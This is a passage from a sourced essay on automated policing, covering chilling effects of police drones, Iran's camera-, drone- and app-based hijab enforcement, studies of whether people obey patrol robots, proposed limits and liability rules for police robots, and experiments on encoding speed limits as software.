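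The Act doesn't stop police from filming a crowd. It also lets them run the recording through face recognition later, under separate and looser conditions. People can't tell which of these the operator of a drone at a demonstration intends, and may stay away for fear of either.

### Chilling effects

Lawyers say surveillance has a chilling effect when people give up something lawful, such as attending a protest, because they think someone is watching. Deterring crime, which police want, is a different effect, but the same drone could have both.

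American courts have been reluctant to act on surveillance's chilling effect alone. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that people could not sue over the US Army's monitoring of political activists merely because knowing about it discouraged them. They had to show a more concrete harm.

Researchers have found chilling effects in several studies of other kinds of surveillance. In an experiment published in 1980, Gregory White and Philip Zimbardo asked people for their opinions on legalising marijuana. Those who had been warned that the authorities might see a recording were less willing to argue for legalisation. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded a random subset of 255 participants that the government monitors the internet, then showed all of them an invented post about American air strikes. The reminder made participants who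 considered surveillance justified less willing to voice an opinion they thought was unpopular.

Those experiments measured what people said in an artificial setting, but Jonathon Penney studied real behaviour in *Chilling Effects* (2016). He found that views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney couldn't control who knew about the surveillance, so other events may explain part of the fall.

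None of the three studies tested drones, so their results may not apply to them. Online monitoring is invisible and constant, whereas a drone appears for a few minutes and then leaves. Its effect might be weaker for that reason, or stronger because police may follow it. The effect also depends on the consequences of being seen. In Iran, for example, the authorities have used drones to find women who do not cover their hair.

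The direct evidence from Chula Vista consists of complaints. Residents on the west side told Wired that drones had followed them or lingered over their backyards. Molina said people usually don't notice a drone overhead. Both can be true, because people who know about the programme may worry about drones they never see, or mistake a hobbyist's drone for a police one. Any chilling effect on behaviour would then depend more on the programme's reputation than on the flights, and a study that compared only the minutes with and without a drone overhead would miss it.

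Researchers could run a better test with a new programme. Before the first flight, they could count people in parks and at demonstrations and ask residents how they use their gardens, then repeat this a year later in areas with and without drones. San Francisco's trial measures how quickly police close calls, which won't show whether people change their behaviour. Without such figures, residents who have changed their habits will also struggle to show a court the concrete harm required under *Laird*.

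## Drones and dress enforcement in Iran

Women in Iran can easily show the kind of concrete harm that American courts expect from people who object to surveillance. The law requires them to cover their hair in public, and the authorities fine, arrest and sometimes flog those who don't. In September 2022, Mahsa Amini, aged 22, died after the morality police detained her over her headscarf. Security forces killed more than 500 people while suppressing the protests that followed, and police then eased enforcement. In April 2024, police stepped it up again in a campaign called the Noor ("light") plan.

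Much of what outsiders know about the technology behind this campaign comes from investigators whom the UN Human Rights Council appointed in late 2022. Iran has never let them into the country, so they worked from interviews, court documents, copies of text messages, video and Iranian news reports. They report a finding when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" it, a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial.

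### Cameras in the air, at a gate and on the road

The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found in its *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2025) that in April 2024 the state used drones in Tehran and southern Iran to check whether women were covering their hair. Its longer companion paper, *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025), dates the drone use to May and describes two cases. On 10 May, a camera drone looked for uncovered women at the Tehran International Book Fair. On 16 May, the state-affiliated Mehr news agency published video of drones doing the same on Kish, an island off the southern coast.

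The mission relies on news coverage for both cases. Mehr had a reason to publicise the flights, since women who have heard about a drone may cover their hair even if it never films them.

The mission also describes face recognition software, reportedly installed in April 2024 at the entrance to Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran. Security staff reportedly turned away about 200 women who were not wearing a chador, a full-length cloak, as well as men in T-shirts or sportswear. Students protested at the university the next day. Guards can see a missing chador without software, so the software's main use would be to identify the student.

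Surveillance cameras on major roads are believed to be used to find uncovered women, according to the Associated Press's *UK report warns Iran is stepping up electronic surveillance of women* (2025). One woman told the mission that a camera near an airport had recorded her number plate and alerted the police, who stopped her and took the car.

### From a sighting to a penalty

The best-documented tool is a phone app called Nazer, which the mission obtained and examined. Police and state-vetted members of the public use it. A user who sees an uncovered woman in a car selects the type of violation and enters the place, date, time and number plate. The app flags the car for the police and immediately texts its registered owner, warning that police will impound the car if the owner ignores the message. In September 2024 the authorities extended Nazer to cover women in taxis, ambulances and public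 transport.

Women on foot have no number plate, so the authorities need another way to identify them. *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026), by the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, reports that agencies in Isfahan combined surveillance cameras with contactless card readers and IMSI catchers, devices that imitate phone masts to identify nearby phones. The table lists the steps for women in cars and women on foot.

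| Step | Woman in a car | Woman on foot |
|---|---|---|
| Sighting | Nazer user, road camera or officer | Officer, bystander, fixed camera or drone |
| Identification | Number plate | Officer on the spot, face recognition, phone or bank card |
| Warning | Text to the car's owner | Text to the woman, sometimes to a male relative |
| Penalty | Impounded car, sometimes prosecution | Arrest, fine or other court sentence |

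In June 2024 the police announced the release of 8,000 cars they had impounded over the dress rules. To get a car back, a woman had to go to a police station and pay fees, sometimes waiting for hours with "hundreds" of others. Some women lost weeks of income because they needed the car for work, and others could not drive sick parents to hospital.

Prosecutors also used the images. The mission reviewed judgments in which courts relied on "pictures submitted by the police" as proof of indecency. Most of the women had to pay a fine.

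Armed police may also stop a car that has been flagged for dress violations. In July 2024 an officer in Mazandaran province, on the Caspian coast, shot at a moving car and paralysed a passenger, Arezou Badri. Police had already registered the car for dress violations. They said that the driver had disobeyed an order to stop and that the shooting had nothing to do with the hijab.

Women have little chance to dispute a sighting. In 2025, Iranian media reported that some texts gave no time, place or evidence, and that some women had received them without having left home. Other texts went to fathers and husbands, who could then pressure the woman. In France, opponents of police drones can at least challenge a written flight order in court.

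### The drone's part in the chain

A drone can look over a crowd at a book fair for women breaking the dress code faster than an officer on foot can, but its pictures don't include their names. To punish a woman, the police must either send an officer to stop her or match her picture with a record. The mission did not link either of the drone flights it described to a text message, a fine or an arrest. Some of the police pictures used in court may have come from drones, but the judgments the mission reviewed don't show whether they did.

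Little is known about how autonomous these drones were. The one at the book fair is described in one news headline cited by the mission as a quadcopter, a type that a person usually flies by remote control. The mission doesn't say who flew it or whether software or a person picked out the uncovered women. It reports that the authorities have used artificial intelligence to identify women on the street, but doesn't connect this to the drones.

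The division of labour is clearer with Nazer, where a person decides that a woman is breaking the rule and the software sends the warning. Shaheen Sardar Ali, a member of the mission, told UN News' *Iran protests* that a vetted citizen can file a complaint about someone who has "just passed by".

### More women without headscarves

By early 2025, the mission had received credible information that many women and teenage girls in provinces including Tehran, Markazi and Razavi Khorasan no longer wore the hijab, even as the state was adding these tools. In more traditional communities, some women said they stayed indoors because the extra police on the streets frightened them, but they did not mention drones.

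In May 2025 the police texted a woman to say they had identified her without a hijab for the fifth time. She had 48 hours to arrange on the police website for her car to be impounded for two weeks. The police had evidently detected her easily, but four earlier sightings had not persuaded her to cover her hair.

Later that year, enforcement appeared to be hardening. UN News' *Iran*, on the mission's briefing to the General Assembly in October 2025, said that the morality police had reportedly returned to the streets and that surveillance had allegedly intensified. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) recorded at least 50 cafés, restaurants and other businesses that the authorities closed between June and October for serving uncovered women. That October, an official in Tehran announced a force of 80,000 trained volunteers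 to monitor dress. In December, nineteen months after Mehr's drone video, the authorities reportedly arrested two organisers of a sports event on Kish after pictures of uncovered women competing spread online.

But in *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* (30 June 2026), Kaviani reported from Tehran that the patrols had largely vanished and uncovered hair was commonplace, though the change was uneven and the law remained. In September, women told the Associated Press (*Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures*, 2026) that they could go uncovered even in places where they had long had to be most careful. One had run an errand at a government office without a headscarf.

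Punishment had not stopped. In June 2026 a court in Qom sentenced the singer Parastoo Ahmadi and eight colleagues to 74 lashes each over a 2024 online concert in which she appeared with uncovered hair and bare shoulders, according to CNN's *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (2026). On 19 July the authorities closed at least seven cafés and restaurants in Tehran. CNN also found Iranian media reports of closures in half a dozen cities, and prosecutors in South Khorasan, in the east, closed ten cafés. Closing a café pressures its owner to turn away uncovered women, without inspectors having to identify any of them.

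### Why the state held back

Officials blame the war for limiting hijab enforcement. Israel and the United States began air strikes on 28 February 2026 that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In September, a senior official said "war conditions" were preventing the authorities from enforcing the hijab as widely as they wanted, according to Iran International's *War conditions curb mandatory hijab crackdown, Iranian official says* (2026). The Associated Press reported that Abdolhossein Khosropanah, who heads a state council on culture, complained that others replied "there's a war, let's not make trouble" whenever the subject came up.

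War alone does not explain the retreat, which began earlier. Parliament had passed a harsher hijab law that was due to take effect on 13 December 2024, but the Supreme National Security Council suspended it, six months before Israel's first strikes of June 2025. The UN investigators found more repression after those strikes, including reports that patrols had returned. The 2026 war lasted longer and killed the country's leader, which may be why it had the opposite effect. Officials who want stricter enforcement also have a reason to blame the war, since that implies the retreat is temporary.

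Fear of unrest fits the timing better. A government spokeswoman said in January 2025 that parts of the suspended law "could have had social consequences". Stephen, in *Iran's women are ditching hijab. Why regime dares not stop them* (August 2026), also points to the fear of reviving the protests that followed Amini's death. The state was still willing to use force, and in January 2026 it killed thousands of people while suppressing protests that had begun over the economy. But its leaders may have concluded that arresting women over their hair could start another uprising. If so, war and fear of unrest are parts of the same explanation, because the war made a new uprising more dangerous to them.

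The change may also be smaller nationwide than it appears in reports from Tehran. Kaviani's report opens on the city's Valiasr Street. The Associated Press relied largely on social media videos and phone calls with women in Tehran, including a student from its affluent north. Iran International, a broadcaster based outside Iran, publishes videos that viewers choose to send, and those viewers are more likely to oppose the rules.

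Pressure was greater in some places. Iran International reported that a Revolutionary Guards commander in North Khorasan planned to revive groups that verbally warn people about their dress. Government supporters in Qom formed a human chain to demand enforcement, and viewers described advertisements for the mandatory hijab in Mashhad. But the retreat extended beyond wealthy parts of Tehran. Khosropanah complained that staff in some government offices and pharmacies were ignoring the rules. Hardliners may exaggerate to win support for a crackdown, so their complaints are weak evidence of how many women go uncovered. Researchers could get a better estimate by counting covered and uncovered women in dated videos of the same streets in several cities.

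### Watching without punishing

Easy detection makes people comply only if they expect a penalty. HRANA, a human rights group, estimated that the authorities acted against 30,629 women over the dress rules in 2024 and arrested at least 644 of them, or about one in 48. The others could still face warnings, fines or the loss of a car, so many had reason to be afraid. But each penalty took up the time of officers, courts or car pound staff, and drones can't do their work.

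If the police in a district can penalise ten women a day and 100 go out uncovered, each has a 1 in 10 chance of a penalty that day. If 1,000 do, the chance falls to 1 in 100, even if drones spot them all. Better detection lets the police penalise more women only when they are finding fewer than they can penalise. Each woman who goes uncovered also slightly lowers the risk for the others, so disobedience can spread once enough people join in. Pedestrians similarly weigh the risk of stepping in front of a car that always yields.

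Technology could also reduce the police work needed to punish women. The woman whom the police told to arrange the impoundment of her own vehicle would have done part of that work herself. The suspended law would have gone much further, with fines of up to $12,000, more than a typical year's pay, and blocks on the passports and driving licences of women who couldn't pay. The authorities could have imposed these penalties on many women without sending officers to find them. The council stopped the law anyway, which suggests that the state was limited by what its leaders were willing to risk as well as by how many women its police could process.

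None of this shows that the technology failed. The investigators did not measure how often the cameras identified the wrong person, and the reports include no comparison of women's dress in places with and without drones. Surveillance may have deterred some women from going uncovered. It's also unclear whether the authorities stopped flying the drones or kept flying them and ignored the footage.

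The text about a fifth sighting shows that the police have counted sightings of at least some women. If Iran's leaders decide they can risk a crackdown, the police could begin with those women.

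## Patrol robots and whether people obey them

The drones over Iran could film a woman without a headscarf, but only a person could stop or fine her. Police forces and property owners have also used ground robots, which can stand in someone's way and speak to them. These robots can't arrest or fine anyone either, so they keep order only if people take notice of them. Researchers have tested whether people do, mostly in university buildings.

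### The robots on patrol

The best-known patrol robot is the K5, which the Californian company Knightscope leases to police forces and property owners. It is egg-shaped, stands about five feet (1.5 metres) tall, weighs nearly 400 pounds (180 kg) and drives itself around a set area. It has cameras, including thermal ones, and can read number plates, but it has no arms.

The San Francisco animal charity used a K5 against an encampment in 2017. The charity said there were fewer tents and car break-ins after the robot arrived. Knightscope denied that anyone had brought it in to clear away homeless people. Some people put a tarpaulin over the robot, knocked it over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. The charity withdrew it that December, after the city threatened fines and the robot attracted a lot of bad publicity. Nobody compared the block with similar ones nearby, so the tents may have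 moved to nearby streets.

Knightscope has made bigger claims about Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, where it says the police's K5 cut crime reports by 46% and raised arrests by 27%. In *Regulating Police Robots* (2023), the legal scholars Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari advise great caution about these figures. The city's police chief admitted that there were few examples of arrests made because of the robot, although it had helped officers investigate attacks on itself.

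New York's police began testing a K5 in the Times Square subway station in September 2023. It worked from midnight to 6 a.m., and passengers could press a button to speak to a person. The city paid about $9 an hour for it, which Mayor Eric Adams pointed out was less than the minimum wage. But an officer accompanied it at the start of the trial, so the rent was only part of the cost. The robot also couldn't use stairs. The police retired it by February 2024, saying the pilot was complete.

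In September 2021 two robots called Xavier patrolled a busy housing estate in Singapore for three weeks. HTX, a government technology agency, had programmed them to recognise smoking in prohibited places, badly parked bicycles and, under the Covid rules of the time, gatherings of more than five people. When a robot detected one of these, it gave a warning and alerted a control room. One stopped beside elderly residents watching a chess game and played a message telling them to keep a metre apart. Isaacs and colleagues cite Singapore as a place where police used robots to crack down on smoking, but HTX said it was not using them to identify or punish offenders during the trial.

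Chinese police have put robots beside officers and at road junctions. In February 2025 a humanoid robot in a fluorescent vest walked with officers in Shenzhen and waved to passers-by. That December, Hangzhou stationed a robot at a junction, where it copies an officer's hand signals in time with the traffic lights. It also plays a reminder when a rider stops over the line or has no helmet. Wuhu, in Anhui province, introduced a similar robot in January 2026. Isaacs and colleagues mention earlier Chinese models that were closer to enforcement, including patrol robots that compared faces with a database of suspects and one that recorded traffic offences and identified the drivers.

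A robot on display only has to be visible, but enforcement, as in Iran, also requires identifying people and penalizing them, and the robots did only part of this.

| Robot | What it could detect | What it did | Who could impose a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| K5, San Francisco | People and vehicles near the building | Filmed them | Police, if the charity called them |
| K5, Times Square | People in the station | Filmed them and offered a help button | Police officers |
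| Xavier, Singapore | Smoking, bad parking, gatherings | Gave a warning and alerted a control room | Officers, but not through the trial |
| Hangzhou traffic robot | Riders over the line or without helmets | Played a reminder | Traffic police |

The Shenzhen robot was there for display. The Hangzhou robot comments on what individual riders are doing, but a rider who ignores it faces no penalty unless the traffic police follow up. Its reminders could still change behaviour. Hangzhou could test this by comparing the number of riders over the stop line before and after the robot arrived, both at its junction and at one without a robot.

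### Following a robot through smoke

In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire to test whether people would follow a robot that had already malfunctioned. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, their Georgia Tech paper, reports that they recruited 42 volunteers, most of them students, without telling them the purpose. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and in some cases sent it into the wrong room first and twice round in a circle. In others the robot stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down. While the volunteer sat behind a closed door, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The robot, now lit up in red, pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted door the volunteer had come in by.

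All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it make mistakes a few minutes earlier. Robinette said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* that he had expected only some of them to follow it. In smaller follow-up tests, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Most participants said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would have programmed it to mislead them.

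With only 26 people, the true share who would follow could be as low as about 87%, which is still very high. It is less clear whether they were obeying the robot. The hallway they had come in by was full of smoke, so it made sense to look for another way out, and the researchers did not compare them with people who had only the exit signs. Robinette's co-author Alan Wagner has continued the work at Pennsylvania State University, and in a talk eight years later, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) still reported that people tend to rely on robots when they should not.

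### A robot at the door

People usually gain nothing by obeying a guard, unlike when they follow a guide's directions. *Robot authority and human obedience* (Agrawal and Williams, 2017) reports a test of whether people leaving a public building in Sydney would obey a robot guard. On two Sunday afternoons, a two-armed robot stood in front of an exit, blocking the button that opened the door, and told people to use another exit 30 metres away. In one version it held a sign reading "The exit is Closed", and 29 of 37 people (78%) went to the other exit. In a second version it had no sign, but rose up and spread its arms if people kept approaching, and 29 of 48 (60%) obeyed.

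People rated the second version as more aggressive, so intimidation evidently did not help. It may not have hurt either, because the researchers removed the sign when they added the gestures, and a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in 13. People who disobeyed reported feeling less safe, but some may have answered the wrong way round, because they had to rate how safe they felt on a scale where 5 meant extremely unsafe. Nobody tested whether a chair in front of the door with the same sign on it would work as well as the robot, and it might have.

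Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, tested whether people would break a rule because a robot asked them to. They placed a small wheeled robot outside two locked Harvard dormitories, where notices told students not to let strangers in. A hidden operator steered the robot and had it ask passers-by, "Would you let me in?"

Only 3 of 16 people on their own let the robot in, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When the researchers added a box of cookies and the branding of an invented delivery company, Robot Grub, 16 of 21 people on their own let it in. Among those who said the robot might be a bomb, 7 of 8 individuals and 6 of 7 groups helped it anyway. People may have helped out of politeness as much as trust in robots. Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 report in which undercover agents managed to follow airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

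### A robot boss and a human one

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, a University of Manitoba study, compared how well a person and a robot could keep people working at a very tedious task. Participants could quit at any time, but if they protested, the experimenter urged them to go on. Vice's *a robot made me do it* reports that 86% kept working when the experimenter was a 27-year-old man in a lab coat, and 46% when it was a knee-high humanoid robot with a high-pitched voice. A taller robot with a deeper voice might have done better. Some participants may also have been obeying the researchers who set the robot up, in which case the 46% overstates the robot's own authority.

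A newer experiment at the University of Toronto suggests that people are more willing to accept help from a robot assistant than from a robot in charge. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes how two researchers randomly assigned 32 people to one of two versions of Pepper, a humanoid robot. One version ran the experiment, and the other assisted a human who was in charge.

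### What makes people comply

People cooperate more with a robot that looks as if it has a legitimate job. The Robot Grub branding had this effect at Harvard, and several people in the staged fire said they had trusted the robot because of its illuminated sign. A uniform would probably help too, though none of these experiments tested one on a robot. In 1974 the psychologist Leonard Bickman found that pedestrians in Brooklyn were more likely to do as a stranger asked if he was dressed as a guard. Police who dress robots in reflective vests may be counting on the same response.

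Evidence is mixed on whether people respond better to a robot when they believe a human is operating it. At Harvard, people who thought the robot was acting by itself were no more or less likely to help it. But in an earlier study that Booth and colleagues cite, people playing patients trusted a remotely controlled medical robot more when they could see its operators. The Toronto result is consistent with this. Seeing a person in charge may matter more than guessing who is steering, which would support New York's decision to start its K5 with an officer alongside.

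An emergency also seems to raise compliance, because people have little time to think and want directions. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot that had made mistakes, but in the smoke they followed it. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020), a paper from Penn State, notes that people leaving a building tend to form calm crowds and follow them, so a robot that persuades the first few people may lead many more. The paper also lists politeness, a human-like face and speech among the features that increase trust, which fits the failure of the raised arms in Sydney.

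### From the university to the street

People obeyed robots most often when they wanted what the robot offered. Everyone in the smoke wanted to get out, and the robot appeared to know how. A smoker told by a robot to put out a cigarette wants to keep smoking and already knows how to stop. The Manitoba experiment is closer to the smoker's case, because participants wanted to quit the experiment and the robot told them to continue. More than half refused.

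Obeying also took little effort. In Sydney it meant a walk of 30 metres, and most people met the robot once, when it was still a novelty. Someone who passes a patrol robot every day will learn what happens to people who ignore it. In Seoul, people who worked all day beside delivery robots soon stopped paying them much attention. If no officer ever comes, people may also stop paying much attention to a patrol robot's spoken warnings.

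Studies in university buildings also leave out people who have a reason to resent the robot. Students had no reason to resent a robot delivering cookies, but some people in San Francisco saw the K5 as an attempt to drive them off the pavement, and attacked it. *Urban robotic experimentation* (While, Marvin and Kovacic, 2020) notes that engineers have traditionally developed robots in laboratories and factories, largely separated from people, so cities have become the place to find out how the public reacts.

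Being in a group could make people more or less likely to obey a robot. At Harvard, groups were more willing than individuals to help the robot, perhaps because nobody felt solely responsible, but a crowd that enjoys defying a robot could also make disobedience easier. A city could compare a robot, a fixed loudspeaker and a human warden by placing each in the same no-smoking area on different days and counting how many people put out their cigarettes. If the loudspeaker worked as well as the robot, the city could avoid paying to rent the robot.

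### Limits on what police robots may do

The laws that limit police officers were not written with robots in mind. Isaacs and colleagues would apply most of these limits to robots, but would not give robots the powers that officers have. American officers need reasonable suspicion to stop someone, which protects people from arbitrary detention whether an officer or a robot stops them. Officers may also pat down a person they have stopped if they fear a weapon, but a robot's remote operator is in no danger, so there is little reason to let the robot do the same. Isaacs and colleagues doubt that robots should stop people at all, because people may not see being stopped by a machine as fair.

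They also want elected bodies to approve police robots before the police use them. New York's police acquired the K5 and a robot dog without the city council's approval, using money from seized assets. Each approval should cover only the robot's current abilities, so that police have to ask again when it gains new ones. If a company added face recognition to a patrol robot through a software update, for example, the council would have to vote again.

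Whether to arm the robots is the most disputed question. In 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives attached to a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot. In 2022 San Francisco's governing board approved a policy allowing police to use lethal force with robots, then reversed itself after a public backlash. Supporters argue that a remote operator, who is not in danger, can wait longer before using force, or use a Taser where an officer on the scene would have fired a gun. Critics reply that people find it easier to hurt someone they see only on a screen.

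Isaacs and colleagues reject weapons that choose their own targets, and see a strong case against arming police robots at all. For places that allow armed robots anyway, they propose stricter rules than officers face. The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor approved its use, and an independent body would review every case in public. Lawmakers might also allow robotic force only where it replaces lethal force with something less dangerous.

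In October 2026, before Atlanta's police had any armed robots, council member Liliana Bakhtiari introduced the H.A.L.T. (Human Authority over Lethal Technology) Act. The US defence secretary had just announced a military command for autonomous warfare, and Bakhtiari expected the technology to reach city police. The council took up the measure on 19 October and halted armed robots, according to Ritchie (2026) in *Atlanta City Council halts ‘robots with guns,’ endorses Starbucks boycott*.

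Reports differ on how far the ban goes. Abusaid (2026), in *'Robots with guns'*, describes a ban on police acquiring AI tools that can use lethal force without human oversight. WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful* (2026) describes a wider ban on the city buying or accepting weaponised AI systems, and reports Bakhtiari's view that it would cover drones that fire Tasers. The narrower ban would not cover a Taser drone with a human pilot, or the Dallas robot, because a person decided to detonate it. Neither ban would affect unarmed patrol robots like the K5, or private owners who put them on the pavement.

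### Who answers for a wrong instruction

An unarmed robot can do harm because people may act on what it tells them. In 2019 a woman in Huntington Park pressed the emergency button on the city's K5 robot to report a fight. A voice from the robot told her to step out of the way. The button sent calls to Knightscope instead of the police, and someone else had to phone for help.

Isaacs and colleagues argue that liability for harm should depend on how the harm came about. If an officer deliberately uses a robot to do something unlawful, such as ordering peaceful protesters off a public square through its speaker, the police should be liable as if the officer had done it in person. If the police give the robot a proper task and it malfunctions, for example by waving cyclists through a red light, the manufacturer should normally have to show that it was not at fault. The police could still be liable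 if they had used the robot for something it was not designed to do, or where a breakdown would be especially dangerous. Isaacs and colleagues give the example of putting the K5 in Times Square station, with its crowds and deep tracks.

In the remaining case, the robot does its job in a harmful way that nobody foresaw, for instance by clearing a corridor quickly but sending everyone towards a locked door. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that the police and the manufacturer might then share liability, and that the police should bear more of it when the robot is more autonomous. The usual argument about self-driving cars is that passengers should bear less liability as the car does more, because they have less control. Isaacs and colleagues justify the difference by saying that police work depends on judging people's intentions, and that there is no evidence robots do this better than officers.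 Greater liability would give police a reason to supervise their robots.

An injured person might still get no compensation. Under the American doctrine of qualified immunity, officers don't have to pay damages unless they broke a "clearly established" right, which in practice often requires an earlier ruling on nearly identical facts. In one case, a ruling that police could not set a dog on someone lying down did not help a man who was sitting with his hands up. Courts would rarely have ruled on a new kind of robot. Isaacs and colleagues therefore propose a compensation fund modelled on the American one for vaccine injuries. A tax on the robots would pay for it, and the rate would be higher for models with weaker safeguards or more successful claims against them.

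According to The Christian Science Monitor, Robinette and colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous places must either work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning. A warning may not be enough, because some of their volunteers followed the robot after hearing that it had broken down. Switching off a faulty robot's lights and speaker, or removing it, would be safer.

People also need to know whose instruction they are hearing. Ignoring a police officer's lawful order can be an offence, and an order given through a robot's or drone's speaker still comes from the officer. It is much less clear that anyone must obey a message selected by software, and someone on the street can't tell the two apart. A police force could require its robots to announce when an officer is speaking and to keep a record of every message. This would also help anyone harmed by following an instruction.

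## Writing a traffic rule as code

Before software can warn or fine anyone, somebody has to write down exactly what counts as breaking the rule. A speed limit ought to be the easiest rule to write as code, because the program only has to compare two numbers. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Gregory Conti and John Nelson, who taught at the US military academy at West Point, and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog tested whether it is. They called their paper *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*

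### Fifty-two programs for one commute

The researchers took speed data from a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute and prepared a file of the speed limits along the way. They gave both to 52 computer science students at the academy and allowed them two weeks. Each student, working alone, wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets.

The researchers gave three groups of students different instructions, which Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) quotes. One group was to implement "the letter of the law". Another was to follow the law's intent, which Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes as tolerating minor infractions. The third received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and the researchers also explained it in person.

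The students' programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability*. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) reported that a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in that hour, on a route where police stationed at most two cars a day and often none. At one reading per second, 500 tickets would amount to just over eight minutes of speeding. Students who followed the letter of the law were especially likely to write programs that issued far more tickets than an officer would.

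Much of the spread came from decisions that a speed limit leaves open. Students had to decide how much speeding to tolerate. Officers usually ignore the first 5 to 10 miles an hour above the limit, but this allowance isn't posted on road signs. Students also had to decide whether a run of readings above the limit was one offence or many, a question that rarely arises for an officer with a speed gun. The readings did not show whether the driver was at fault, either. On hills, the Prius exceeded the limit even when its cruise control was set to that speed.

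The researchers later asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All of them said no, except one who wanted a secret exemption for herself.

### One minute of driving

Suppose the speed limit is 30 miles an hour and a sensor records a car's speed once a second for a minute. It records 32 for 20 seconds, 29 for 5, 33 for 20, 30 for 5 and 37 for the last 10. The table shows how many tickets the driver would get from each of five programs. It also shows how many the driver would get if the sensor had been reading 2 miles an hour too high and someone corrected the readings.

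| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets from the readings | Tickets after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit | 50 | 30 |
| Each unbroken stretch above the limit | 3 | 2 |
| Each stretch above the limit, ignoring breaks under 10 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| Each stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 | 0 |
| Each stretch more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 | 0 |

If the sensor took two readings a second, the first program would issue 100 tickets for the same minute, while the other totals would not change. An engineer who upgraded the sensor would double the driver's fines without any change to the law.

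The researchers concluded that governments should not leave such choices to outside contractors, because someone with the authority to make rules should decide the small details of the code. They suggested having a body set standards for these systems and letting anyone examine the code.

Legal advice may not be enough to get the software right. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) had 15 teams turn part of the US bankruptcy code into software that advises the public. Six of the teams paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Most of the tools, including those built with a law student's help, gave wrong advice and made the law stricter than it is, and the teams did not notice. A speed limit is simpler than this partly vague statute, but the West Point students also tended to write harsher code when they had only the text of the rule.

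### Rules written for lenient officers

Even with a careful specification, police would have to decide whether to ticket every violation the software found. Hartzog and his co-authors argue against doing so because legislators expected officers to overlook some offences, people sometimes have to break a law to show that it is bad, and someone who cannot break a rule has not chosen to obey it.

Speed limits are the usual example of the first claim. Hot Air's *Why robocops need to be less efficient than human cops* (2014) quotes Hartzog's view that lawmakers assumed "a certain amount of human discretion" when they wrote speed limits. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, describes a Maryland highway with a 55 mph limit, where a driver who obeyed it would risk being hit from behind. He calls strict laws with limited enforcement "optimal hypocrisy". Askland (2015) makes a similar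 point about radar cameras, which catch minor speeders under laws aimed at serious ones.

If lawmakers chose a speed limit of 55 mph on the understanding that police would stop people at 65, a program that issues tickets at 56 enforces a stricter rule than they intended. A driver stopped by an officer can also explain that they are taking someone to hospital. American law often excuses a person who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm, but a speed sensor cannot detect the driver's reason.

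Officers do not use their discretion evenly. On Chicago roads where Black drivers made up half of all drivers, they accounted for 70% of police stops on average, according to UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*. White drivers accounted for fewer than 20% of stops on roads where they made up half of the traffic. *Man vs. Machine* found that in Lafayette, Louisiana, drivers ticketed by officers were more likely to be African American or female than drivers ticketed by cameras.

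Leniency can also be biased. In Florida, where fines rise sharply at 10 miles an hour over the limit, nearly a third of speeding tickets are for exactly 9 over. Officers were writing down lower speeds to spare drivers the higher fine. A Princeton study, reported by Voice Media Group, found that they did this more often for white drivers than for Black and Hispanic drivers.

Phone data make it harder to attribute some of these gaps to differences in how people drive. List, Brandon and colleagues (2023), in *High-Frequency Location Data Show That Race Affects the Likelihood of Being Stopped*, used location data from drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft to see how fast each person was going, and found that race affected who got a speeding ticket. The sample contained only about 1,400 tickets, and Lyft drivers have more reason than most to obey the law. According to the University of Michigan's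 Ford School, the researchers concluded that some officers prefer to enforce the law against minority drivers and suggested that well-placed cameras could help.

Cameras remove the officer's choice of whom to stop, but officials still choose where to put the cameras. A city that installs most of its cameras in one neighbourhood will mostly fine the people who drive there, much as where Chula Vista put its launch sites affected whose streets the drones crossed.

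Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge police bias but still want to keep some inefficiency in the system, so that when a government automates one stage, such as detecting offences, people stay involved in judging or punishing them. Deliberately ticketing only some offenders would be hard to defend, though. Hot Air raised the idea of a program that tickets only one speeder in four, and asked what anyone could tell the family of someone killed by a speeder it had let go.

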